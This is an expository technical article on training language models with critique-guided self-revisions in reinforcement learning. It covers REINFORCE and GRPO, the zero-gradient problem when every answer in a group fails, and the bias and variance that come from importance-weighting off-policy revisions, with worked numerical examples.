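# Training on Critique-Guided Self-Revisions in Reinforcement Learning

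## How a critique-guided revision enters reinforcement learning

Training on critique-guided self-revisions is a way to improve a language model using its own revised answers. The model answers a question, a critic writes a critique of the answer, and the model revises the answer using the critique. The critic may be a person, a program, another model or the same model. A training step then changes the model's weights so that it answers better in the future, preferably on the first attempt and without a critic.

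Suppose a model is asked how many whole numbers from 1 to 100 are divisible by 3 or by 5. It counts 33 multiples of 3 and 20 multiples of 5, adds them and answers 53. The critique reads: "You counted the multiples of 15 twice." In its revision, the model subtracts the 6 numbers that appear in both counts from 53 and gets 47, which is right.

Training could use this material to discourage the answer 53. It could also encourage the answer 47, as a reply either to the question alone or to the question together with the failed attempt and the critique. The methods in this field differ mainly in which of these inputs they pair with the revised answer.

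A model can critique and revise its own answers without further training. In *Self-Refine* (Madaan, Tandon and colleagues, 2023), a single model with fixed weights wrote the answer, the feedback and the revision, for up to four rounds. In one example, the model adds up the numbers from 1 to N with a loop, writes in its feedback that this is slow and that a formula exists, and then rewrites the function using n(n+1)/2. Across seven tasks, the revised outputs beat one-step outputs by about 20 percentage points on average. Scores on maths word problems barely changed, with GPT-4 going from 92.9% to 93.1% and GPT-3.5 staying the same, because the models could not tell when an answer was wrong. ChatGPT's feedback on the maths answers was "everything looks good" in 94% of cases. When an outside source flagged the wrong answers, the gain rose above 5 points.

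The model also carries nothing over from one question to the next. The survey *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning* (Tayal, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes feedback at inference time, which improves a single episode, from feedback in training, which changes how the model behaves afterwards. The model can retain the counting lesson only if its weights change.

### Policy, reward and the REINFORCE update

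A language model with weights $\theta$ gives a probability to every possible answer $y$ to a prompt $x$. In reinforcement learning this distribution goes by the name of policy, written $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$. The model writes one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time, so the probability of a whole answer is the product of its token probabilities. Products of hundreds of small numbers are awkward, and practitioners work with the log-probability, which is a sum:

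$$\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) = \sum_t \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}).$$

Here $y_{<t}$ stands for the tokens before token $t$. A judge then scores the finished answer with a reward $R(x,y)$, in the counting example 1 for 47 and 0 for anything else. The aim of training is to raise the expected reward, meaning the average over the answers that the policy itself would write:

$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)}\left[R(x,y)\right].$$

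Nobody can differentiate a right-or-wrong verdict with respect to the weights, but this turns out not to matter. Williams (1992), in *Simple Statistical Gradient-Following Algorithms for Connectionist Reinforcement Learning*, showed that it is enough to sample an answer, look at its reward and take a small step. His rule, REINFORCE, reads in present-day notation:

$$\Delta\theta = \alpha\,(R(x,y) - b)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x).$$

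The gradient at the end is the direction in weight space that makes this answer more likely. The step size is $\alpha$, and $b$ is the baseline, a reference reward. The difference $R - b$ is the advantage. The step makes the answer more likely when the advantage is positive and less likely when it is negative.

Williams proved that this step points, on average, along the gradient of the expected reward, provided that the baseline does not depend on the sampled answer. The baseline is there to reduce noise. It drops out of the average, as Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on the subject, also notes, and the reason is only that the probabilities of all possible answers sum to 1 whatever the weights are:

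$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)}\left[b\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\right] = b\,\nabla_\theta \sum_y \pi_\theta(y \mid x) = b\,\nabla_\theta 1 = 0.$$

Both results assume that $y$ is sampled from the distribution whose log-probability appears in the formula. This is easy to overlook because it holds, or nearly holds, in ordinary training.

### GRPO and the group in which every answer fails

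Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), the older standard, trains a second network, typically about as large as the policy, to predict the baseline. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which saves compute by dropping that network. It samples a group of $G$ answers to the same question and uses their mean reward as the baseline.

$$A_i = R_i - \frac{1}{G}\sum_{j=1}^{G} R_j$$

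The original version also divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Several later methods omit this step because, as Lambert explains, it gives extra weight to questions that the model almost always gets right or almost always gets wrong. The mean includes each answer's own reward, so the baseline depends on the answer, but this only multiplies the advantage that an independent baseline would give by a constant $(G-1)/G$.

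If two of eight answers are right, the mean reward is 0.25, so each right answer gets an advantage of +0.75 and each wrong one gets −0.25. If all eight are wrong, the mean and every advantage are 0. The update then multiplies all eight gradients by zero, and the model learns nothing from them. The same happens when all eight are right, though the model then has less left to learn.

If a single answer is right with probability $p$, all $G$ answers in a group are wrong with probability $(1-p)^G$. *AMDKernelVault* (2026), a paper on training models to write code for graphics chips, calculates this for a success rate of 6% and groups of eight. Since $0.94^8$ is about 0.61, more than 60% of the groups yield no gradient.

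More training does not reliably fix this. In *Advancing LLM Reasoning with Natural Language and Numerical Feedback*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B-Base, a small open model, using reinforcement learning with numerical rewards. Their best version still failed all four attempts at about 29% of its training questions. *Max Out GRPO Signal* (2026), which calls such questions the "dead zone", reports that plain GRPO solved only about 35% of a hard problem set even with 16 tries per problem. *Train Less, Learn More* (2026) found that training checkpoints with a larger share of questions the model never answered correctly had worse relative performance (r = −0.86). This correlation does not establish that those questions caused the worse performance, since a weaker checkpoint will fail more questions whatever the cause of its weakness.

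Some remedies involve no critique. *DAPO* (2025) samples extra questions and discards those whose sampled answers are all right or all wrong, which keeps every batch full of usable gradients. But this does nothing for the hard questions, which, as *Reinforce-Ada* (2025) points out, are the most likely to be discarded. *Reinforce-Ada* draws more samples for them instead.

*Gradient Starvation in Binary-Reward GRPO* (2026) argues that the signal disappears because GRPO subtracts the group mean. If every right answer instead gets +1 and every wrong one −1, regardless of the rest of the group, an all-failed group produces a gradient again, and on average that gradient raises the chance of at least one success in $G$ tries. Failed answers therefore hold some information, but lowering the probability of eight wrong answers gives only a weak hint about what the right one looks like.

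A revision can supply the right answer itself. Whether it is worth the computing depends on a simple comparison, which *Rationale-Guided Policy Optimization* (2026) spells out for guided answers in general. Draw $K$ plain answers, and if they all fail, draw $K_g$ more with guidance, each succeeding with probability $s$. The chance of at least one success, if the draws are independent, is

$$1 - (1-p)^K(1-s)^{K_g},$$

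against $1 - (1-p)^{K+K_g}$ for the same number of plain answers. Guidance wins exactly when $s > p$.

Zhang and colleagues measured something close to $s$ for critiques, using questions that their trained model kept failing. With critiques that only marked the solution as incorrect, about 2% of the revisions succeeded, and adding the correct final answer did not help. With step-by-step critiques, 36% succeeded, and 55% of the questions got at least one successful revision. This is a large difference on questions where $p$ is close to zero, and it comes from the content of the critique.

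### The same weights under a different prompt

Song, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback*, use $x_0$ for the first-turn prompt, which contains only the question. The model samples its first answer $y_0$ from $\pi(\cdot \mid x_0)$, and the critic writes a critique $c_0$. The question, first answer and critique together form the revision prompt $x_1$, and the model samples the revision $y_1$ from $\pi(\cdot \mid x_1)$. Even when $y_1$ is correct, the question of how to train on it remains, because nobody supplies $c_0$ in ordinary use, and training has to change $\pi(\cdot \mid x_0)$ to improve the answers users get on the first try.

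In reinforcement learning for language models, "off-policy" usually means that an earlier copy of the weights wrote the text and the weights have been updated since. A critique-guided revision can be off-policy even if the weights haven't changed. In the loop of Zhang and colleagues, the same frozen copy of the model writes both the first answers and the revisions, and only the prompt differs. A policy is a distribution over answers to a given prompt, so changing the prompt is enough to change the distribution.

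In the counting example, once the model has read that it counted the multiples of 15 twice, it is almost certain to write "subtract the 6 numbers that appear in both counts". Given only the question, it may be quite unlikely to write this, which would explain why it first answered 53. The revision might even begin "You're right, I counted some numbers twice", which would be a strange reply to the question alone. So $y_1$ is on-policy for the revision prompt but off-policy for the first-turn prompt. If it is used in the REINFORCE formula with $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_1 \mid x_0)$, the formula no longer computes what Williams proved it computes. In principle, an importance weight, the ratio of the text's probabilities under the two prompts, can correct this.

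### Four uses of a revision

One way to avoid the problem is to use supervised fine-tuning instead of reinforcement learning. In *Training Language Models with Language Feedback at Scale*, Scheurer, Campos and colleagues (2023) paid people to write feedback on a model's summaries of Reddit posts. A version of GPT-3 wrote five revisions of each summary, and the same model picked the one that best incorporated the feedback. Fine-tuning then raised the log-probability of that revision given the post alone. Supervised fine-tuning can use text from any source, so it does not matter that the model saw the feedback before writing the revision. However, the method only raises probabilities, and the update does not use rejected revisions or poor first drafts.

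Another option is to keep the critique in the prompt and reinforce the revision as the second turn of a conversation. The update then changes $\pi(\cdot \mid x_1)$, the same distribution that the revision was sampled from. The drawback is that the first turn can benefit only indirectly, through the weights that both prompts share. Song and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on two-turn conversations and then tested its first answers. On Knights and Knaves, a family of logic puzzles about truth-tellers and liars, accuracy was 0.352, slightly below the 0.373 that GRPO reached without a second turn. They conclude that this kind of training does little for the first answer. The one big exception was the Binary Matrix puzzle, where two-turn training reached 0.950 and single-turn training 0.125.

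*MulFeRL* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) gained more from the second turn. When every answer in a group fails, a critic summarises the failures in one piece of feedback, and the model samples a new group with that feedback in a reserved slot of its reasoning. If some of the new answers are right and some wrong, GRPO applies as usual, with the feedback still in context. If all of them are right, GRPO has no contrast to work with, so the method compares them with the previous round's failures instead. Qwen2.5-7B-Base, trained this way on 4,000 maths problems, averaged 46.3% over eight benchmarks, against 39.6% with plain GRPO. Practice at revising can apparently improve ordinary answers, but how much seems to depend heavily on the task and the set-up.

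Zhang and colleagues train the first turn by inserting the revision into the group of first answers and treating it as a reply to the question alone. With eight failures and one correct revision, the group mean is 1/9, so the revision gets an advantage of +8/9 and each failure gets −1/9. Without the revision, every advantage would be zero and the model would learn nothing from the group. Song and colleagues also update the first-turn policy with revisions, but use a different baseline. In its summary of the field, *More Than a Score* (2026) describes this practice as using successful refinements "as off-policy guidance". The description is accurate because the model wrote the revision in response to a prompt that included the critique, but is trained to produce it from the question alone.

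Hübotter, Lübeck and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation*, avoid the mismatch by sampling no revision. They keep the original answer, put the feedback into the prompt, and recompute how probable each token of that answer is now. The same model with the feedback in view is the self-teacher, and its verdict on each token becomes the advantage:

$$A_t = \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, f, y_{<t})}{\pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})},$$

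where $f$ is the feedback. In the counting example, the step that simply adds 33 and 20 should become less probable once the model has read the critique, and those tokens would get a negative advantage while the correct count of 33 multiples of 3 might keep an advantage near zero. The training text is on-policy, because the model wrote it from the question alone. An all-failed group is no obstacle either, since the advantages do not come from comparing rewards. They come from the model's own reading of the feedback, so a model that misreads the feedback will reinforce the wrong tokens.

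## Why text the policy did not sample changes the update

Revisions break the sampling assumption behind REINFORCE. Training should improve the policy's distribution over texts given the question alone, $p(y) = \pi_\theta(y \mid x_0)$, but revisions are sampled from its distribution given the revision prompt, $q(y) = \pi_\theta(y \mid x_1)$.

### The importance-weighted gradient

The standard repair takes one line of algebra. The gradient is a sum over all possible answers, and multiplying and dividing each term by $q(y)$ turns that sum into an average over revisions:

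$$\nabla J = \sum_y p(y)\,(R(y)-b)\,\nabla \log p(y) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim q}\left[\frac{p(y)}{q(y)}\,(R(y)-b)\,\nabla \log p(y)\right].$$

The ratio $w(y) = p(y)/q(y)$ is the importance weight. If the critique made a text ten times as likely, that text appears ten times too often among the revisions, and the weight cuts its influence to a tenth. The trainer records $q(y)$ when it samples the revision and then treats that value as a constant.

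*Baselines and Score Centering in Policy Gradient Estimation* (Han and Hu, 2026) shows that the weight also keeps the baseline from biasing the update when the text comes from any other policy. The baseline contributes $b$ times the average of $w \nabla \log p$ over revisions. This average equals the average of $\nabla \log p$ over first-turn answers, which is zero. All of this requires that $q(y)$ is above zero wherever $p(y)$ is. Song and colleagues write out the weight for revisions, with a separate denominator for each one because each follows its own critique. Their final algorithm drops the weight, however, because variance hurt their training more than bias did.

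Suppose the earlier counting problem has three possible answers, and the critique adds the hint that the pattern repeats every 15 numbers. Answer A is the wrong total, 53. Answer B is right and uses the ordinary method of subtracting the double-counted numbers. Answer C is right and uses the hint: each block of 15 contains 7 suitable numbers, which makes 42 up to 90, and 5 more follow. Each answer has one logit, the raw score that the softmax function turns into a probability. The gradient of $\log p(y)$ is $1 - p(y)$ for the logit of $y$ and $-p(y')$ for the logit of each other answer $y'$. Averaged over first-turn answers, the exact gradient on the logit of an answer $y$ with reward $r(y)$ is $p(y)(r(y) - 0.10)$, where 0.10 is the current expected reward.

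| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| First-turn probability $p$ | 0.90 | 0.09 | 0.01 |
| Revision probability $q$ | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| Importance weight $p/q$ | 4.5 | 0.3 | 0.02 |
| Exact gradient | −0.09 | 0.081 | 0.009 |
| Gradient without weights, baseline 0.1 | −0.65 | 0.207 | 0.443 |

Under the exact gradient, B gains nine times as much as C because the policy samples B nine times as often. Without weights, C gains more than twice as much as B.

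### What the update optimises when the weight is dropped

With the weight gone, the update is the gradient of a different objective:

$$\sum_y q(y)\,(R(y)-b)\,\log p(y).$$

This is supervised fine-tuning on revisions, except that each revision counts in proportion to its advantage and a negative advantage means "write this less". Le Roux, Bellemare and colleagues (2025), in *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE*, analyse this objective for off-policy text in general. They rewrite it in terms of the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one distribution lies from another that is zero when they match. For rewards of 0 and 1, the loss that training minimises is, up to a constant,

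$$s\,\mathrm{KL}(q^{+} \,\|\, p) - b\,\mathrm{KL}(q \,\|\, p),$$

where $s$ is the share of revisions that succeed (0.8 in the example) and $q^{+}$ is the distribution of the correct ones. So the update pulls the first-turn policy towards the correct revisions, and a positive baseline pushes it away from revisions in general. Expected reward does not appear anywhere.

With a baseline of zero, which amounts to imitating the correct revisions, the minimum is $p = q^{+}$. If the revision distribution stays fixed, training ends with B at 0.375 and C at 0.625. Both answers earn the same reward, so the split between them comes from the critique.

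The exact gradient, followed in small steps from these starting probabilities, instead moves nearly all the probability onto B. The policy samples B more often and so reinforces it more often, which makes it more common still. Both end points have an expected reward of 1. If counting in blocks carries over to harder problems, the shift to C is a gain that ordinary training would probably never have produced. If it is only the way the critic tends to write solutions, the model has picked up a habit it was never rewarded for.

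The choice of baseline now also determines whether B keeps any probability, whereas on-policy it only affects noise. Suppose the trainer uses 0.8, the mean reward of the revisions. The advantages then average to zero over the revisions, so the gradient on the logits is −0.16, 0.06 and 0.10 at every step, however the policy has changed. The gap between C's logit and B's grows without limit, and C ends up with all the probability.

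Yao, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Group-Relative REINFORCE Is Secretly an Off-Policy Algorithm*, give an example in which the unweighted update converges to an action that isn't the best one. Their three actions earn rewards of 0, 0.8 and 1, and the sampling policy picks them with probabilities 0.3, 0.6 and 0.1. The mean reward is 0.58, so the pushes on the three logits are −0.174, 0.132 and 0.042. The policy converges to the second action because the best one is sampled too rarely. A critic whose advice usually yields a decent repair and only occasionally a complete one would create the same imbalance if the judge gives partial credit.

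### What weighting costs

One reason not to always use the weight is that, in repairing the bias, it also removes the extra emphasis that revisions give to B and C. These two answers make up 80% of the revisions but, after weighting, carry only a tenth of the total weight, exactly their share among first-turn answers. On average, then, training on weighted revisions has the same effect as training on the model's own first answers, and C gains 0.009. Le Roux and colleagues make the same point about correct text in general: when the weight is close to zero, so is the gradient, and a model can take a very long time to learn a good answer that it rarely writes.

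The other reason is noise. The usual measure of it is the second moment of the weights, their average square, which in the example is

$$0.2 \times 4.5^2 + 0.3 \times 0.3^2 + 0.5 \times 0.02^2 \approx 4.08.$$

The effective sample size turns this into a count of useful samples. Fakoor, Aubry and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Batch Decide, On- or Off-Policy*, express it as a fraction of the batch:

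$$\frac{(\text{mean of } w)^2}{\text{mean of } w^2}.$$

The mean weight is 1, so the fraction is about 0.245, and 100 weighted revisions are worth roughly 25 samples from the policy itself.

That figure is a rule of thumb, and it is too pessimistic in this small example because it ignores the rewards. Almost all of the 4.08 comes from answer A, whose advantage is only −0.1, while the correct answers, which carry most of the information, now make up 80% of samples instead of 10%. The variance of the gradient, summed over the three logits, is about 0.022 for a weighted revision and 0.119 for an ordinary first answer. Weighting the revisions would therefore be worthwhile for answers this short.

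Real answers run to hundreds of tokens, and the weight of a whole text is the product of the ratios at every token. Suppose the second moment at each token is 1.02, which means the model's next-token probabilities are nearly the same under the two prompts. Over 500 tokens the second moment is $1.02^{500}$, or about 20,000, so it would take about 20,000 revisions to match one on-policy sample. If the logarithms of the weights are roughly normally distributed, the median revision has a weight of about 0.007, and the heaviest one in 1,200 or so carry half of the total weight. Most batches would contain none of these heavy revisions, so most updates would be tiny, with a much larger one whenever a heavy revision appeared. *VESPO* (Shen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes the same mechanism, in which small deviations per token compound and the variance grows exponentially with length.

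No weight can bring back an answer that never appears among the revisions. Suppose the critique tells the model to avoid the ordinary method, so that B has a revision probability of zero. With a baseline of zero, the weighted gradient is −0.009 for A, −0.0009 for B and 0.0099 for C. The update lowers B's logit even though B is the policy's most common correct answer. A softmax never assigns a probability of exactly zero, but samplers that discard unlikely tokens do, and a probability of one in a million is effectively zero in a batch of a few hundred.

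### Clipped weights and token-level weights

Practical methods therefore modify or drop the weight, and how they do so matters a great deal for revisions. Shen and colleagues point out that replacing $w$ with another function $\phi(w)$ has the same effect, up to the step size, as sampling from a new distribution proportional to $q(y)\,\phi(w(y))$. Dropping the weight means accepting the revision distribution as it is, while other choices of $\phi$ reweight it.

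Clipping forces the weights into a range. For the three answers, with the baseline still at 0.1, the gradients come out as follows.

| Treatment of the weight | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full weight | −0.090 | 0.081 | 0.009 |
| Capped at 1, no lower limit | −0.083 | 0.075 | 0.008 |
| Forced into the range 0.8 to 1.2 | −0.521 | 0.166 | 0.354 |
| No weight | −0.650 | 0.207 | 0.443 |

The cap barely changes the direction of the update, because it leaves the small weights on B and C unchanged. The two-sided clip raises them from 0.3 and 0.02 to 0.8. The result is almost exactly four fifths of the unweighted update, so the clip removes nearly all of the correction. Han and Hu add that once a trainer clips the weights, the baseline no longer cancels, so adding a constant to every reward changes the update.

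PPO and GRPO clip differently. Fakoor and colleagues explain that these methods remove the gradient for a token with a positive advantage once its ratio rises above the clipping range, and for a token with a negative advantage once its ratio falls below it. Neither case applies to the three answers here. B and C have positive advantages and ratios far below the upper limit, while A has a negative advantage and a ratio far above the lower limit, so the clip leaves the 4.5 on A unchanged. Clipping limits how far the policy moves while reusing a batch, but does little about a mismatch that existed from the start.

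The more common way to avoid the exploding product is to weight each token by only its own ratio, $p(y_t \mid y_{<t})/q(y_t \mid y_{<t})$. This keeps the weights small, but according to *FlashREINFORCE* (2026), they correct only the choice of the next token at each stored prefix, while the prefixes themselves still follow the sampling policy.

The choice between whole-text and token-level weighting could matter more than usual for revisions. Suppose answer C opens with one token that commits the model to counting in blocks of 15, followed by 50 tokens of routine arithmetic that are equally likely under either prompt. The ratios might then be 0.02 for the opening token and 1 for each of the others. Whole-text weighting multiplies every token's update by 0.02. Token-level weighting shrinks only the opening token's update and trains on the other 50 at full strength, so the model gets plenty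 of practice carrying out the block method but almost no training to start it.

*FlashREINFORCE* bounds the gap between the true objective and the token-weighted one by $2A_{\max}\left(\sum_t \varepsilon_t\right)^2$. Here $A_{\max}$ is the largest advantage, and $\varepsilon_t$ is the largest total variation distance between the two policies at position $t$ (the most that their probabilities for any set of next tokens can differ). A distance of 0.01 at each of 500 positions gives a bound of $50A_{\max}$, which is too large to guarantee anything when rewards are between 0 and 1.

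*Stabilizing Reinforcement Learning with LLMs* (2025) explains why token weights work when the policies are close. If each ratio is $1 + \delta_t$ with a small $\delta_t$, their product is roughly $1 + \sum_t \delta_t$, and the token-level objective is a first-order approximation to the whole-text objective. The approximation quickly gets worse as the text gets longer. For example, 500 ratios of 1.01 multiply to about 145, while the first-order formula gives 6. A single token can also make it inaccurate. *Turning Off-Policy Tokens On-Policy* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) bounds the gap between the two gradients by a quantity proportional to $e^D - 1$, where $D$ is the sum of the absolute log-ratios of all the tokens. The first token of answer C alone brings $e^D - 1$ to 49.

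Two other schemes fall between these extremes. GSPO, a relative of GRPO, takes the geometric mean of the token ratios. For the 51 tokens of answer C this is about 0.93, so text that the critique made fifty times more likely is treated as almost on-policy. Shen and colleagues object to this normalisation because texts of different lengths can get the same weight when their true weights differ. *Rethinking Importance Sampling in LLM Policy Optimization* (2026) favours multiplying only the ratios up to and including the current token. This accounts for the tokens that led to each position, with less variance than the full product. In the example it would give every token of C a weight of 0.02, which keeps the correction but also leaves the gradient very small.

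Several methods built specifically for revisions replace the weight with a shaping function that favours unfamiliar tokens, which gives up on unbiasedness deliberately.

### Negative advantages on improbable text

Lowering the probability of a bad revision is riskier than imitating a good one. The imitation objective has a maximum, but the logarithm of a probability has no lower limit, so an objective that rewards making text less likely can keep improving indefinitely as the text's probability approaches zero.

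In on-policy training, the downward push on an answer's logit fades as the policy stops sampling that answer. With off-policy data, the push can continue because the answer may still be common in the data. In the three-answer example with a baseline of 0.1, the unweighted gradient on the logit of A is $-0.02 - 0.7\,p(A)$. Even when the first-turn policy almost never produces A, each update still lowers its logit by about 0.02 times the step size, because A makes up a fifth of the revisions.

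Failed revisions are especially likely to skew the update because they may contain phrasing that the model would hardly ever produce without a critique in view. Suppose a failed revision has a one-in-a-million probability as a first-turn response but makes up a tenth of the revisions. The unweighted update then penalizes it 100,000 times as often as on-policy training would, even though users would almost never have seen it.

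Le Roux and colleagues showed that ordinary stale data can cause this damage. They sampled 16 answers to each of 7,473 grade-school maths problems from Llama 3 8B, gave each a reward of +1 or −1, and trained on that fixed set in a single pass. Plain REINFORCE improved the model at first, but then accuracy collapsed. By the end, the output was overwhelmingly degenerate and often lacked the "The answer is" line that the grader checked for. Discarding all the wrong answers made training stable but gave substantially lower accuracy than their own method, so the wrong answers did contain useful information.

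Le Roux and colleagues' method, Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE (TOPR), gives correct text a weight of 1, as in supervised fine-tuning, so the model can learn a good answer quickly even if it rarely writes it. Wrong text gets its whole-text importance weight, capped at 1. As the policy becomes less likely to write a wrong answer, this weight falls towards zero, and the updates do less to reduce that answer's probability further. They prove that the resulting objective has an upper bound, and that it would have none if the weight on wrong text had any minimum above zero.

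Full importance weighting did as well as TOPR in the default set-up, though its gradients grew steadily larger as the policy moved away from the data. To test what kept it stable, a second experiment raised the share of wrong answers to 60% and loosened the separate limit on gradient size. Importance weighting then made the model worse, raising the share of bad reasoning outputs from 12% before training to 31%. TOPR also did worse than in the default set-up, but it still improved on the starting model.

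However, TOPR does not remove the critic's influence. At the start of the A/B/C example, its update is identical to the unweighted one, because A's weight of 4.5 is capped at 1 and both correct answers get a weight of 1. The pressure on A later fades, as it should, but the correct answers still settle at 0.375 and 0.625 because TOPR imitates correct text in whatever proportions the sampler supplies it.

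### When the best policy stays put

An update can be biased and still have the right destination. Cao, Yuan and Xie (2026), in *Anatomy of Off-Policy Policy Gradient*, ask which off-policy updates at least leave the optimal policy alone. They consider every update of the form

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \mu}\left[\omega(y)\,A(y)\,\nabla \log \pi(y)\right],$$

where $\mu$ is the sampling policy, $\omega$ is any weight and the baseline inside $A$ depends only on the question. They call an update consistent if it averages to zero at the optimal policy $\pi^*$, so that training which arrives there has no reason to leave.

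Their Proposition 1 finds only two ways to satisfy this. Without a KL penalty, $\omega$ must be the whole-text importance weight at the optimum, up to a constant factor for each question (texts whose reward equals the baseline are exempt, since their advantage is zero anyway). With a KL penalty there is an alternative, which needs no weights but does need a particular baseline. The penalty replaces the reward by

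$$R(y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)},$$

where $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is a fixed reference policy and $\beta$ sets the strength. The baseline must equal the optimal soft value, which is the best average of this penalised reward that any policy can reach.

The proof starts from the total push on a text, $M(y) = \mu(y)\,\omega(y)\,A(y)$. For the update to vanish at every prefix, $M$ must divide among the possible next tokens in the same proportions as the probability under $\pi^*$. Applying this at every token of a text makes $M(y)$ proportional to $\pi^*(y)$, so $\omega A$ is proportional to $\pi^*/\mu$. At the optimum of the penalised problem, every text has the same penalised reward and therefore the same advantage. If that advantage is not zero, $\omega$ must be the importance weight, up to a constant factor. If the baseline makes it zero, every push is zero whatever the weight,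 even if none is applied. The group mean of the penalised rewards is such a baseline, because at the optimum each reward equals the mean.

In the A/B/C example, with the initial first-turn policy as the reference and $\beta = 0.2$, the optimal policy multiplies the probability of each correct answer by $e^{5} \approx 148$ and then rescales all the probabilities to sum to 1. The result is about 0.06 for A, 0.85 for B and 0.09 for C. B is still nine times as common as C, even though C dominates the revisions and the update uses no importance weights. Cao and colleagues show that the update performs gradient descent on the variance of the penalised reward. That variance is a simple quadratic here, so with three free logits the update reaches this optimum from any starting point. The penalty thus removes the critic's preference between equally good answers, but it also prevents C from ever gaining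 on B, however useful the new method might be elsewhere.

Consistency means only that the optimum is a resting point. It does not guarantee that training from another policy moves towards it. The proposition also gives only necessary conditions. For the penalised route, Cao and colleagues prove a performance guarantee, but it assumes that the sampled data covers whatever any policy in the class might write, a demanding requirement for revisions that all follow the same critique. The argument also requires deterministic transitions, a condition met by appending tokens to a prompt but not by a tool or website that replies unpredictably. GRPO as people usually run it also differs from the update in the theorem, including in how it applies the penalty. Le Roux and colleagues left the penalty out, as did Yao and colleagues in their GRPO experiments.

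Most of this literature studies stale weights, or a text-generation engine whose arithmetic differs slightly from the training engine's. Yao and colleagues found that removing the importance weights from GRPO changed almost nothing, while removing the clip made training collapse, but they state that their experiments cover only data from older policy versions. Copying the latest weights to the sampler reduces the mismatch caused by stale weights, but a revision stays off-policy until the model would write the same thing without the critique.

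Cao and colleagues show that lowering the baseline by a constant adds a pull towards the sampling policy, which they interpret as useful caution where data is limited. This pull keeps the policy close to an earlier version of itself if that version is the sampler, but if the sampler is the same model with a critique in its prompt, it pulls the policy towards whatever the model writes in response to the critique, including wrong revisions.

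## Early methods: imitating revisions and the SCoRe experiments

The first methods for training on critique-guided revisions imitated the revisions and did not include them in the policy gradient. Imitation learning from language feedback (ILF) and Constitutional AI, from 2022 and 2023, fine-tuned a model on revised answers just as if they were good examples from any other source. SCoRe, from 2024, used reinforcement learning, but it reinforced each revision under the prompt that had produced it.

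### Choosing one revision and imitating it

Scheurer and colleagues applied ILF to Reddit summaries. In this method, a scoring function picks the best of several feedback-guided revisions, and the model learns to imitate that revision given only the question. A copy of the model in training may write the revisions, and the cycle can repeat after each update.

Scheurer and colleagues derive this procedure from an importance-sampling formula. They start from an ideal distribution over answers, $p^*(y) \propto e^{\lambda R(y)}$, in which better answers are more common and $\lambda$ sets by how much. Nobody can sample from it directly, so they sample revisions from $q$ and correct for the difference:

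$$\sum_y q(y)\,\frac{p^*(y)}{q(y)}\,\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x_0).$$

The numerator of the weight is the ideal distribution, whereas the numerator in the policy-gradient correction is the current policy. The denominator, $q(y)$, is intractable because it sums over every first answer and every piece of feedback that could have led to $y$. The researchers therefore assume that $q$ is about the same for all revisions, and justify this by the high quality of human feedback. Taken literally, the assumption is far from true. Two 40-token summaries whose average log-probability per token differs by only 0.1 differ in probability by a factor of $e^4$, or about 55.

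Their next step makes the assumption harmless, though. For two revisions $i$ and $j$ of the same answer, the ratio of the weights is

$$\frac{w_i}{w_j} = e^{\lambda(R_i - R_j)}\,\frac{q(y_j)}{q(y_i)},$$

and they let $\lambda$ grow without limit. The revision with the higher score then takes all the weight, whatever $q$ is. The rule that remains is to train on the best revision and ignore the rest. The price is that the ideal distribution has changed too. They wanted a diverse set of good answers, and the limit puts everything on the single best one. In practice the model imitates the best of a handful of revisions, so it also picks up whatever the feedback made common among them.

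### ILF as Bayesian inference

Scheurer and colleagues also give a second derivation. Let $I = 1$ mean that an answer is of high quality. The aim is to raise the log-probability that the model's answer is good, and for any distribution $q$ over answers this has a lower bound:

$$\log p(I{=}1 \mid x_0) \;\ge\; \sum_y q(y) \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x_0)\,p(I{=}1 \mid x_0, y)}{q(y)}.$$

Expectation-maximisation, a standard algorithm in statistics, raises this bound by alternating two steps. The E-step improves $q$ with the policy fixed, and the M-step improves the policy with $q$ fixed, by fine-tuning on samples from $q$. In ILF, the E-step consists of writing feedback, revising and selecting. In Bayesian terms, the policy is a prior belief about what to write, and training updates it using the feedback as evidence. Reinforcement learning with a KL penalty has a similar Bayesian interpretation,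 and Scheurer and colleagues present ILF as the counterpart of that method for language feedback.

The M-step fits this account exactly, but the E-step fits it only loosely. For a fixed policy, the best $q$ is the posterior, which is the policy's distribution reweighted by quality. In the earlier counting example, where answers B and C are right and A is wrong, the posterior gives B a probability of 0.9 and C 0.1, the same nine-to-one ratio as in the policy. Among the correct revisions, B's share is 0.375 and C's is 0.625. Converting these shares to the posterior would require an importance weight with the policy's probability in the numerator, which ILF doesn't use.

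Scheurer and colleagues argue that revisions should be better than first answers because the first answers are already reasonable and the feedback is informative. This is plausible, but better answers are not necessarily closer to the posterior, and the usual guarantee that expectation-maximisation never makes things worse depends on an E-step that tightens the bound. The Bayesian account justifies fine-tuning once a good $q$ is available, but does not establish whether a critic's revisions supply one.

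### Results on summaries

The annotators in the summarisation experiment covered 5,000 posts, addressing only the most important shortcoming of each summary. OpenAI's interface did not let customers fine-tune the instruction-tuned GPT-3 that wrote the summaries and revisions, so Scheurer and colleagues trained the original 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 instead. The revisions were self-revisions only in a loose sense, because the trained model had not written them.

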